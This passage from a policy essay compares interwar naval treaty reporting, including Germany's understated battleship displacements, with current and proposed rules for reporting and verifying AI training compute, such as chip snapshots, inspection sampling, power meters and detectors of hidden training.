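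A company that trains a model and keeps it for its own use does not have to publish this report. A large developer instead sends a state office a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from New York's public records law. Developers may also remove trade secrets and other sensitive material from what they publish, but must keep the full version for five years. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

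**Other states.** A similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the approach of all three states, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. The states could also pool what they learn. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

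No federal law requires developers to report large training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required such reports from October 2023, for planned training as well as training already under way. It also required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations a second and 100 gigabits a second of network bandwidth. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the order showed that such reporting is workable, but concedes that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a developer tried to deceive.

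Congress may still override the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws but let the federal government block unsafe models. Congress has passed neither proposal.

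Even if every developer complied, these laws would do little to reassure another country. The naval powers reported to their rivals, whereas an American developer reports to a state office and the public. The Chinese government can read what the developer publishes on its website, but not its confidential reports. The American thresholds are also a hundred times the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues, so a developer could use fifty times as much compute as that cap allows without having to report to California or New York.

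### Reports under the proposed agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Seven include a registry of where chips are, five require reports on how owners use their computing power, and four require an authority's approval before training. A registry is probably the easiest of these to accept, because it reveals how much equipment a company has but not what it is working on.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires much more reporting than the naval treaties did. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a government would have to give the treaty's technical body all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The draft sets no fixed waiting period, so a run could start as soon as the American and Chinese inspectors approved it. The technical body would approve a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer would report each one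 it made during the run.

A naval equivalent would have been to show the other powers the complete drawings of every battleship. The draft tries to limit the harm to developers by letting them keep the code and data on site. The technical body's staff could read the data there under supervision, but could not take any data or storage devices away. They would still learn a great deal about how a company trains its models, so companies and governments might well refuse.

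Governments would also have 120 days to submit a register of every chip cluster above the permitted size, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. They would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 treaty as a precedent because its parties provided inventories of their capital ships and promised to report replacements. The inventory is a good parallel, although it covered only 70 ships. The 1936 treaty is a closer precedent for notice of new training runs, because in 1922 the powers did not promise to report a ship before they started building it.

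| Rule | Content | Timing | Recipient | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 treaty | Key dates, displacement and dimensions of new capital ships and carriers | "Promptly" | Other parties | None |
| 1930 treaty | Type, displacement, dimensions and largest gun of most other warships | Within a month after the keel, and again after completion | Other parties | None |
| 1936 treaty | Annual programme and fifteen particulars of each ship | Four months before the keel, and within a month after completion | Other parties, in confidence | None |
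| EU AI Act | Evidence that a model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold | Within two weeks of meeting it or knowing that it will | European Commission | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model |
| California SB 53 | Model report, internal risk assessments, incidents | By release; every three months; 15 days | Public and Office of Emergency Services | None for training compute |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Model report, internal risk assessments, incidents | By release; every three months; 72 hours | Public and a state office | None for training compute |
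| Scher and colleagues, training | Code, data and estimated FLOP | Before the run | Treaty's technical body | American and Chinese inspectors |
| Scher and colleagues, chips | Location, type, number and serial numbers | Within 120 days, then every 90 days | Treaty's technical body | Inspections |

### What a report achieves without a check

A report commits its author to a statement that someone may later prove false. Under the 1936 treaty, a navy gave each ship's displacement before construction and again after completion. If the finished ship was too heavy, the government had to admit it or put a false figure in writing. New York's law similarly forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The state could penalise a developer for such a statement without showing that the model had hurt anyone. But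 the law does not require reports to state training compute, so the state could not accuse a developer that left it out of misreporting it.

Detailed reports can also reveal honest misunderstandings. All three naval treaties required a single displacement figure, so a British report on *Nelson* would not have shown whether the figure included the water in the ship's torpedo protection. Similarly, a single total for training compute does not show whether the developer counted reinforcement learning and synthetic data. If the developer had to list each stage separately before starting, a regulator who counted differently would notice while there was still time to make the run smaller.

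Even a detailed report does not show that its contents are true or that nothing has been left out. Japan declared *Mogami* at 8,500 tons, and a punctual report with every box filled in would have contained the same false number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the AI reporting regimes it examined has an independent technical means of confirming the stated compute or checking that developers have disclosed all relevant runs.

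The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study is more optimistic about agreements without inspectors. Germany repeatedly broke the Treaty of Versailles despite its elaborate inspections, while the study judged that the parties to the naval treaties had honoured them without any. It concluded that compliance depended much more on whether countries had freely agreed to the terms than on supervision. But the study could count only the violations that were discovered, and inspectors find more of them. Its verdict on the naval treaties is also too generous, because the Japanese cruiser *Mogami* weighed more than Japan reported.

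The study's point about consent is more convincing. Turkey and Greece both wanted to avoid a naval race that neither could afford. Their pact relied entirely on each notifying the other, and it was still working after larger treaties had collapsed. The United States and China have less reason to trust each other's reports, because a secret training run could give either a large advantage.

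## False displacement figures and how they could have been detected

In a February 1938 memo, the German navy's high command compared the true size of its battleships with the size it had reported to Britain. The navy had reported 26,000 tons for *Scharnhorst*, which displaced 31,300, and 35,000 for *Bismarck*, which was under construction with the code letter "F" and would displace 41,700. Prosecutors used the memo at the Nuremberg trial, and Harvard Law School Library's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* reproduces it in translation.

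The memo also compares each ship's reported and actual draught, the depth of its hull below the waterline. The navy had understated *Scharnhorst*'s draught by 1.05 metres and *Bismarck*'s by 0.79 metres. The memo lists only one length and one beam (width) for each ship, so the navy apparently reported those correctly. Foreign observers could check length and beam from a quayside or a photograph, but much of what determines a ship's weight is under water.

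On 13 November 1935 the German naval attaché in London, Captain Erwin Wassner, told the Admiralty that *Scharnhorst* and its sister ship *Gneisenau* would displace 26,000 tons and draw 7.5 metres. Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025) summarises his notice from the German archives. Both figures match the memo's and so confirm what Germany had declared.

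### Declared and actual weights

The German figures are the most reliable, because the navy recorded them for its own use. The figures for the Italian and Japanese ships come from later reference works. Some of the "declared" weights come from formal reports to other governments, and others from navies' public statements.

| Ships | Declared standard displacement (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess | Source of the actual figure |
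|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* (Germany) | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% | Navy memo, Harvard Law School Library |
| *Bismarck*, *Tirpitz* (Germany) | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% | Navy memo, Harvard Law School Library |
| Four *Zara*-class cruisers (Italy) | 10,000 | 11,326 to 11,712 | 13% to 17% | Modern reference figures |
| *Mogami* (Japan) | 8,500 | About 11,000 | About 30% | Modern estimates, which vary with the year |
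| *Ryūjō* (Japan) | 8,000 | 10,400 after rebuilding | 30% | Naval Historical Center |
| *Lexington*, *Saratoga* (United States) | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% | Naval Gazing |

*Bismarck* may have been even heavier. *Bismarck Weights*, on the Battleship Bismarck Website, adds up the weights of the finished ship's parts and gets a standard displacement of 43,978 metric tonnes, or about 43,300 of the treaty's slightly larger tons. The memo dates from a year before the launch, so the ship could have gained weight afterwards. Some calculations also leave out about 650 tons of drinking and washing water, although the treaty's definition includes fresh water for the crew.

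The British could at least argue that the water in *Nelson*'s torpedo protection did not count, but Germany had no such argument for *Bismarck*, which weighed about 39,600 tons empty, without ammunition, crew or provisions.

### Overweight by design or by accident

Some of the excess weight was not meant to deceive. The US Navy believed that the treaty allowed *Lexington* and *Saratoga* their extra 3,000 tons, and *Ryūjō* gained weight through design changes and later rebuilding.

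*Mogami* is harder to judge. The Japanese navy strengthened the class after the storm of 1935, which is one reason estimates of its weight differ. But the American *Brooklyn* class had the same number of guns of almost the same size and needed close to 10,000 tons. To fit *Mogami*'s guns into 8,500 tons, Japan would have had to build a remarkably light ship. American designers could have worked that out without visiting a Japanese shipyard.

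All four *Zara*-class ships exceeded the 10,000-ton cruiser limit by at least 1,300 tons, which made them capital ships under a strict reading of the 1922 treaty. Designers can underestimate a new ship's weight, but Italy kept treating these ships as 10,000-ton cruisers after it could have weighed the finished ships.

According to a technical study on NavWeaps, the German navy knew before construction that *Bismarck*'s final design was well above the 35,000-ton limit. To reduce the displacement, it considered rearranging the main guns, choosing smaller ones, simplifying the secondary guns or using less armour. The navy's leaders rejected all of these options, decided to build a ship of 42,000 tons and tried to deceive the British and Americans about its size. They also expected Japan to reject the 1936 treaty, which would trigger an escalator clause and make ships of 45,000 tons legal.

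### Raeder's defence at Nuremberg

Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the German navy, admitted that it had broken the agreement with Britain but denied that it had planned to. In Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*, he explains that Germany would have only a few battleships, so the navy divided their hulls into more compartments to make them as hard to sink as possible. The extra internal walls added a lot of steel and made the ships sit deeper, which was a disadvantage in Germany's shallow river mouths. He adds that the designers had not built a heavy warship for years and kept having to send the shipyards new instructions. Raeder said that the navy had reported the original design but not the later growth.

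His lawyer, Walter Siemers, argued that the breach was minor. Germany's agreement with Britain allowed it 183,750 tons of battleships, and its three older armoured ships used about 34,000. The four new ships came to 146,000 tons even by the memo's true figures, so Germany was still within its total. Siemers also pointed out that Britain and Germany had agreed in June 1938 to raise the limit for a single battleship to 45,000 tons.

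Raeder's explanation is fairly plausible for *Scharnhorst*. He testified that in 1934 the navy had expected the ship to reach 25,000 or 26,000 tons with a third turret, so the declared figure may have come from a real plan. Germany also had less to gain by hiding the true weight, because 31,300 tons was below the 35,000-ton limit and the breach was the false report itself.

The explanation does not work for *Bismarck* if NavWeaps is right that the design was too heavy from the start. Even if the ship had grown by accident, Germany could have told Britain. The 1937 agreement let either country exceed the limits if its security required it, as long as it notified the other. When the British prosecutor, Sir David Maxwell-Fyfe, asked Raeder why the navy had not told Britain that the ships had come out 20 per cent bigger, Raeder replied, "I cannot tell you that today."

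Maxwell-Fyfe then pointed Raeder to a line at the end of the memo advising against declaring a larger tonnage than Britain, the Soviet Union or Japan was likely to publish, in case others blamed Germany for an arms race. Raeder answered that the line referred to a future date, and that the navy had not wanted to give the impression that it was making its ships more powerful in attack. He may have been right about the date, because the memo also covers a planned class of battleships called "H".

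However, the plans for "H" are the strongest evidence against him. The memo gives the class a true displacement of 56,200 tons and lists three possible figures to report: 46,850, 45,000 or 43,000 tons, each with its own false draught. The draughts fall with the declared weights at about the rate expected for a hull of that size, so someone had calculated them to match. No shipyard had begun an "H" battleship by February 1938, so these ships could not have gained weight during construction.

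The figure of 46,850 tons is also almost exactly 56,200 divided by 1.2. The memo gives the true displacement of the earlier ships as 20 per cent above the reported one, in the translation that the prosecution read in court (reproduced on the French history website PHDN, 1945). By 1938 the navy seems to have been using the same understatement as a rule of thumb. The tribunal found in its judgment, also on PHDN, that Germany had "falsified" its displacement details by 20 per cent.

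### Calculating weight from draught

Because a ship's displacement equals its weight, anyone who knows the size and shape of the hull below the waterline can calculate what the ship weighs:

W = ρ × L × B × T × C

W is the weight in tonnes, and ρ is the density of sea water, about 1.025 tonnes per cubic metre. L is the length at the waterline, B the beam and T the draught, all in metres. C is the block coefficient, the fraction of an L × B × T box that the hull fills. A barge fills most of its box, while a fast warship with a pointed bow fills a little over half.

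To find the weight that a false draught conceals, an inspector needs only the area of the hull at the waterline:

hidden weight = ρ × waterline area × error in draught

Battleship Bismarck Website's *Bismarck Technical Characteristics* gives *Bismarck*'s waterline dimensions as 241.55 by 36 metres. The hull filled 66 per cent of that rectangle, which makes an area of 5,740 square metres. An error of 80 centimetres then conceals

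1.025 × 5,740 × 0.8 ≈ 4,700 tonnes

or about 4,600 treaty tons. An observer who guessed that the hull filled 70 per cent of the rectangle would have got 5,000 tonnes. NavWeaps' figures for the ship at different loads support the method. They show *Bismarck* sinking 60 centimetres deeper when it took on 3,607 tonnes, which works out at about 4,800 tonnes for 80 centimetres.

The false draught therefore accounts for about 70 per cent of the 6,700 tons Germany concealed. To match the false weight exactly, the navy would have had to declare a draught of about 7.5 metres instead of 7.9. It may have thought that 7.5 would look suspiciously shallow for such a large ship, or it may have taken 7.9 from an earlier design. By the same calculation, *Scharnhorst*'s false draught accounts for about 90 per cent of its excess, so its declared figures were more consistent with each other.

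A foreign designer could have grown suspicious of *Bismarck* without seeing the ship, because its declared displacement was low for its declared dimensions. A 35,000-ton hull would fill only 51 per cent of the box formed by the declared length, beam and draught. The real hull filled about 55 per cent of its box, and *Hood*, another fast capital ship, filled about 56 per cent at full load. A designer who applied 55 per cent to the declared dimensions would have got about 38,000 tons. This would not have proved a breach, since the underwater shape of the hull was secret and a slimmer one was possible.

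Measuring the real draught would have given much better evidence, but only if the inspector also measured the contents of the ship's tanks or saw the ship with them empty. *Bismarck* could carry about 7,800 tonnes of oil and boiler water, none of which counted towards standard displacement. Full tanks lowered the ship by 1.3 metres, more than the 80 centimetres that the navy had concealed. If a British attaché had complained that *Bismarck* was floating too deep, the Germans could have said that it had just refuelled. Checking a declared training run against a data centre's electricity use raises a similar problem, because the data centre also uses power for other work.

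### What British observers inferred

The Admiralty received precise information under the 1935 agreement, and the government passed some of it on to Parliament. In December 1936 Sir Samuel Hoare, the minister responsible for the navy, told the Commons that Germany was building two battleships of 26,000 tons, citing "official information" (Hansard, 1936).

For the larger ship, Hoare cited only an unofficial German publication. But according to the history website Weapons and Warfare, Germany had declared *Bismarck* five months earlier, in July 1936, giving a displacement of 35,000 tons, a beam of 118 feet and a draught of 26 feet. Either Hoare was keeping a confidential notice out of Parliament or the website's date is wrong. The website's article is unsigned and gives no references, so its account of British intelligence deserves some caution.

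According to that account, the Admiralty's Director of Naval Construction noticed that the declared ship was unusually broad and shallow, and concluded that Germany meant to use it mainly in the Baltic, against the Soviet Union. This was a reasonable explanation of the figures he had, and some senior officers agreed with it. It shows how a false report can survive expert study, because he treated the odd dimensions as a clue to the ship's purpose rather than a sign that the figures were wrong.

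By early 1937 some members of the Naval Intelligence Division thought the Germans were probably lying. They suspected a heavier and deeper ship than Germany had declared, with bigger guns and suited to raiding in the open ocean. Maiolo's *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'* (1996) covers the Admiralty's technical intelligence on the German navy in these years.

The British naval attaché in Berlin, Captain Thomas Troubridge, was also wary. In December 1936 he called the naval agreement a masterstroke of German policy and predicted that Germany would abandon it "when the time is ripe". Part of this passage never reached the Foreign Office, possibly because the ambassador thought an attaché should keep to naval matters. Troubridge was writing about Germany's intentions and had not measured anything. After the war he said he had kept an open mind and had hoped the Germans would respect the limits.

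Better evidence came after *Bismarck* was launched in February 1939, when people could see the hull in the water. By then Germany had been building the ship for two and a half years. A British diplomat in Hamburg judged that it was "drawing a good deal more than she should". NavWeaps also reports that British and American naval designers doubted the shallow draught and the declared weight.

Weapons and Warfare attributes the delay to politicians who did not want to know that Germany was cheating. They wanted good relations with Hitler, and admitting the cheating would have put pressure on them to spend more on the navy. That probably made doubts less welcome. But the Baltic theory came from a naval designer, and nobody outside Germany could measure the ship in 1937, so honest uncertainty may explain the delay as much as politics does.

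Even seeing *Bismarck* at sea did not establish its displacement. A British officer who watched it sink in May 1941 told the Daily Express (1941) that it looked "nearer 50,000 tons" than the declared 35,000. *Bismarck's Tonnage*, a New Zealand newspaper article from that September, objected that nobody could judge displacement exactly from a ship's appearance. The officer's guess was close to the ship's weight with full tanks, which NavWeaps puts at about 49,000 tons, but the declared figure he compared it with excluded fuel.

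American intelligence had a much more accurate figure by August 1942. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Tirpitz* (1942), a recognition sheet for *Bismarck*'s sister ship, gives a standard displacement of 41,500 tons, only 200 tons less than the German memo. That figure would have been accurate enough to prove a breach, but the agreement had ended more than three years earlier.

### What codebreakers could read

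Britain and the United States read other delegations' telegrams at the naval conferences. Webster's *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930* reports that the British codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School, intercepted and deciphered 397 messages during the London talks. It could read nearly all the Japanese codes but only part of the American traffic. The French and Italians sent many of their most important messages by diplomatic bag, which codebreakers could not intercept.

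The British learned from these messages what each government wanted and how far it might compromise. They knew before the conference that Japan would ask for 70 per cent of American strength. They later learned that Japan's civilian delegates thought the deal on offer was the best they could get, from a message the codebreakers solved in five days. The codebreakers took five weeks to solve another message, in which the Japanese navy ministry told its delegates to stand firm, and by then the negotiations had moved on.

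The two telegrams that Webster reproduces contain nothing that would have helped anyone work out a ship's displacement. A delegation had to discuss ratios with its government by telegram, but a designer could keep a ship's weight calculations in an office near the shipyard. The British could have learned a true tonnage from telegrams only if someone had put it in one that they could intercept and read. According to the historian John Ferris, who contributed a commentary, even at the conference the intelligence influenced how Britain negotiated more than it influenced Britain's aims.

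### *Gorizia* in dock at Gibraltar

Another navy came closest to inspecting one of these ships by accident. The Italian *Zara*-class cruiser *Gorizia* had gone to Kiel for a naval review during the 1936 Olympics. On the way home, after it left Tangier, its aircraft fuel tank exploded, and it put in to the British base at Gibraltar on 25 August for urgent repairs.

British officials examined *Gorizia* in dry dock and concluded that it exceeded 10,000 tons. Its true standard displacement was about 11,700 tons. The British made no formal complaint, and the ship left for Italy after about two weeks.

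A ship's displacement can be estimated more accurately in a dry dock. Dockyard staff can read the draught as the ship comes in, then pump out the water and measure the hull below the waterline. *Gorizia* was about 180 metres long and 20.6 wide at the waterline. If its hull filled 70 per cent of that rectangle, the extra 1,700 tons lowered it by about 65 centimetres. Its fuel and boiler water could lower it by about another metre, so an observer on the quay could easily have mistaken the illegal weight for a full load of oil. British officials could also have checked the tanks while the ship was in the dock.

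*Bismarck*'s excess was almost four times as large, so it would have been easier to find in the same way. But none of the treaties let one navy ask to examine another's ship in dock, and Germany had no reason to send *Bismarck* to a British dock.

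## Checking a declared training run

British officials could work out *Gorizia*'s weight because they had the whole ship in their dock. An inspector can measure much less from a finished AI model. The model is a file whose size depends on the number of weights in it, not on the amount of computing used to train them, so a model trained with 10^23 FLOP can be exactly as large as one trained with 10^25. To check a developer's figure, an inspector has to examine the training itself, through the developer's records and the chips that did the work, and make sure that the same chips did not carry out another, undeclared run. Chips missing from the inventory are a separate problem, since no record or meter covers them.

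### Snapshots and a record fixed in advance

Most later proposals build on a scheme from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights across many chips. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip and copy its share of the weights into storage that the developer keeps. The firmware would also calculate a hash of those weights, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight, and save the hash where the developer cannot edit it. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew when the next snapshot was due could load harmless weights just before it.

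Meanwhile the developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the training data in the order used, the settings, and a full copy of the weights at regular intervals. Before the run starts, a chip logs a hash of the data and settings, which commits the developer to them. The developer can't later invent a record that leads to the weights in a snapshot, because nobody knew those weights when the chip logged the hash. Committing to the data in advance works badly for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its training data during the run.

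Inspectors then choose chips at random. They check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. For every hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to weights matching that hash.

Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the inspectors repeat only short segments. They load the weights saved at one point, train on the recorded data up to the next saved point, and compare the resulting weights with the developer's copy. Small random differences between chips prevent an exact match, so the test allows a small distance between the two. The inspectors do this on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips with no outside connection that both sides supervise, and learn only whether the record passed. If it did, a program on the same cluster can use the record to calculate the run's total FLOP.

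A developer might try to keep a long run under a cap by reporting it as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows further training of existing models up to 10^23 FLOP. A treaty like that would need an exception to Shavit's rule, and inspectors would have to check where each set of starting weights came from.

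### How many chips to inspect

The number of chips to inspect in each period is

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × (T_m / T)

with

q = [H / (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

Here, p is the chance of detection the inspectors want, and q is the chance that a chip picked at random took part in the run and holds a snapshot of it. H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip performs in a day, and C is the number of chips the developer owns. T is the length of the run and T_m is the time between inspections, both in days. f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.

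Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s, and inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of catching a 30-day run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. They inspect every 30 days, and each chip saves a snapshot about every ten days. At Shavit's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the run needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 per cent of the total. About 95 per cent of those will hold a snapshot, so q is about 0.036 and

s = ln(0.1) / ln(0.964) ≈ 63

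The inspectors need to examine only 63 of the 100,000 chips each month. A cheat gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because each chip then goes through more rounds of inspection. Shavit found that even making a run a hundred times longer reduced the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent.

A lower cap requires more inspections. To catch a run of 10^24 FLOP among the same chips, inspectors would have to examine about 630 chips a month. The formula guarantees detection only for a run that reaches twice H, because a snapshot taken before the run passed the limit isn't evidence of a violation. To catch a run by the time it reaches 10^24 FLOP, inspectors must set H at half that, which raises the number to about 1,250 chips a month.

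Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could find a training run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed 280 inspectors in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a current stock of about 20 million chips. For that many chips and a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same calculation gives more than 4,600 inspectors.

### Faked records

The re-running test comes from proof-of-learning, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for developers to prove they own a model. Other researchers soon found ways to fool it. Inspectors have a harder problem, because a government hiding a run knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on a fake than the run cost. Shavit left open whether any test could reliably stop such fakes.

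*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) collects further tests. Inspectors can require a random order for the training data, which defeats fakes that depend on a carefully arranged sequence. They can check that the model has memorized its most recent training data, as real models do, and that the weights never change abruptly. They also need to read the code, because a program could appear to train a model while loading weights prepared in advance. Experiments on these tests have been limited, and someone may find a new way around them.

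Inspectors do have one advantage, because a developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing every test they will apply to it. Inspectors can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does. The German navy, by contrast, knew how draught and weight were related, so it could match its false draughts to its false weights.

### The layered designs of 2025

Shavit's scheme relies on the logging firmware in each chip, and a government with unlimited physical access can probably defeat the chip's security. Later designs therefore combine several kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six layers: features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for power and other physical signals, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. Each could in principle detect a violation if the others failed.

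Scher and Thiergart discuss many of the same methods but put more emphasis on inspectors, who could make up for technology that does not exist yet. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows that a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues also combines on-chip and off-chip checks with inspectors, cameras and interviews. The report includes cryptographic proofs of training but not re-running declared work.

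| Method | What it observes | Secrets at risk | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power sensors | Electricity use | Few, though possibly a model's design | From a few ordinary meters per site to a sensor on every chip | Trials on single chips and in simulation |
| Network taps | Samples of the data and code that chips exchange | Weights, data and code, unless the analysis stays sealed | New hardware around the chips for the strongest version | Analysis method still missing |
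| Functions in the chip | The chip's own signed log of its work | Few, if the encryption holds | Possibly the replacement of millions of chips | Early versions on sale, probably not secure enough |
| Inspectors and cameras | Chips, cables, power supplies and signs of tampering | Whatever visitors can see | Staff and secure equipment | Usable now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What employees know | Trade secrets that employees might mention | Low | Usable now, but of uncertain reliability |

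Functions built into the chip would give the most detailed evidence, because every other method infers the chip's work from outside. These functions are also the hardest to secure. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Manufacturers can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

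At the speeds of current links, one network tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to record random samples of the traffic. A tap would be most useful between individual chips, but those links are proprietary and extremely fast, and adding a tap would mean redesigning them. Taps between servers are more practical but miss much of the traffic. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of add-on, a secure processor attached to an AI chip, in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

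Interviewing staff needs no new equipment. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. A large illegal project would have to keep a similar group quiet or make do with a much smaller one. But a determined government could choose a few loyal people and watch them closely, and it will need even fewer people if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

### How much error matters

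*Bismarck*'s roughly 20 per cent of extra weight let it keep its heavy guns and armour. Twenty per cent more FLOP does much less for a model. AI developers compare training compute in orders of magnitude, and a 20 per cent increase is only 0.08 of one. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer could get the same benefit by waiting two months. Shavit suggests that missing a violation of less than twice the limit may matter little.

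Inspectors therefore need to rule out that a run declared at 9 × 10^23 FLOP used 5 × 10^24, or that another run of that size took place on the same chips, but they don't need to establish whether the declared run really used 10^24.

An undeclared run is the harder of these to rule out, because it may be a small part of a large site's computing. Over 90 days, 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would be about 3 per cent of that total, compared with a third at a site with 1,000 chips and 0.3 per cent at one with 100,000. An inspector who could account for 90 per cent of the computing would have a useful check on the smallest site but not on the other two. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, even the site with 100,000 chips could not reach the limit in 90 days. Inspection therefore has to be much more accurate under a low cap than under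 a high one.

Baker and colleagues propose checking declared training runs by "compute accounting". Inspectors calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken and compare the result with the chip-hours available. A developer could cheat by claiming that its work ran less efficiently than it did and using the spare time for something else. Such a claim could be plausible, because real efficiency ranges from below 1 per cent of a chip's peak speed to around 90 per cent. Inspectors could prevent this by assuming that all work runs efficiently, but an honest developer with slow code would then be unable to account for some of its chip-hours.

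### What a power meter can rule out

Electricity use seems an obvious check on the total, since every operation takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing even a perfect meter would miss. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the values the chip is multiplying and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. A dishonest operator can therefore run the declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on hidden work, up to

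hidden operations ≤ [D × (r_high − r_low) + ΔE] / r_min

D is the number of declared operations, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each operation might take. ΔE is the uncertainty about the energy used for other purposes, such as cooling, and r_min is the least energy a hidden operation could need. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on Nvidia's A100 chip to find that, in the worst case, a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's whole capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. An actual schedule designed to match the expected energy hid work equal to at least 0.41 times capacity. The worst-case figure fell to 0.059 when inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose the strictest extra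 conditions.

If H100s behaved in the same way, 0.059 of the peak capacity of 10,000 chips over 90 days would be about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the lowest proposed cap. The meter could rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP only at sites with about 2,200 chips or fewer. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which a meter can't confirm. Power readings are useful mainly as an addition to re-running.

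### Training disguised as other work

If a site has declared that it does no training, inspectors do not have to measure total training compute, because any training would be a breach. They only have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and from other work such as scientific simulation.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from once-a-second readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and improved the detector. An operator who controls the chip might falsify its readings, so the method needs tamper-resistant hardware.

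In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this weakness by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200. They took 10 million readings a second and recorded 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power use drops briefly when it updates the weights.

Inspectors are more likely to have a meter for a rack or a whole building than a probe on every chip. In training, the chips pause to exchange results about once a second, which makes a building's power use rise and fall. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) present a detector that follows this rhythm even when its speed drifts. They tested it on simulated power records, so nobody knows yet how well it would work in a real data centre.

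| Experiment | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, readings from the chip | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false positives | 43% to 87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, probe on one chip | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48% to 88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated site meter | At least 96% of training detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% detected over a day against the best disguise, with 0.1% false alarms per run |

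At a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, a busy site running a thousand honest jobs would produce about 31 false alarms, and inspectors would have to follow up each one by other means. These detectors are better suited to choosing what to re-run than to proving a breach.

Disguising a run also makes training slower or less efficient. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The disguise that worked best against the site meter did not slow training, but in small-scale tests it needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. If that holds at larger scales, a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model only as good as one from an open run of about 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which a cap of 10^24 permits anyway. A run worth hiding would have to be several times larger, which would give inspectors longer to find it.

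A more basic objection is that the line between training and inference may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge. Some work that a cap might count is already inference, including much of reinforcement learning and all generation of synthetic data. A detector could correctly classify this work as inference without showing whether the output will later be used for training.

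AI chips also run weather models and other simulations. Inspectors could re-run segments of these, much as they would for training, or ask the owner to move them to ordinary processors. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking whether the claimed use is plausible. For example, inspectors should look more closely at an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather models.

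### Checking inference

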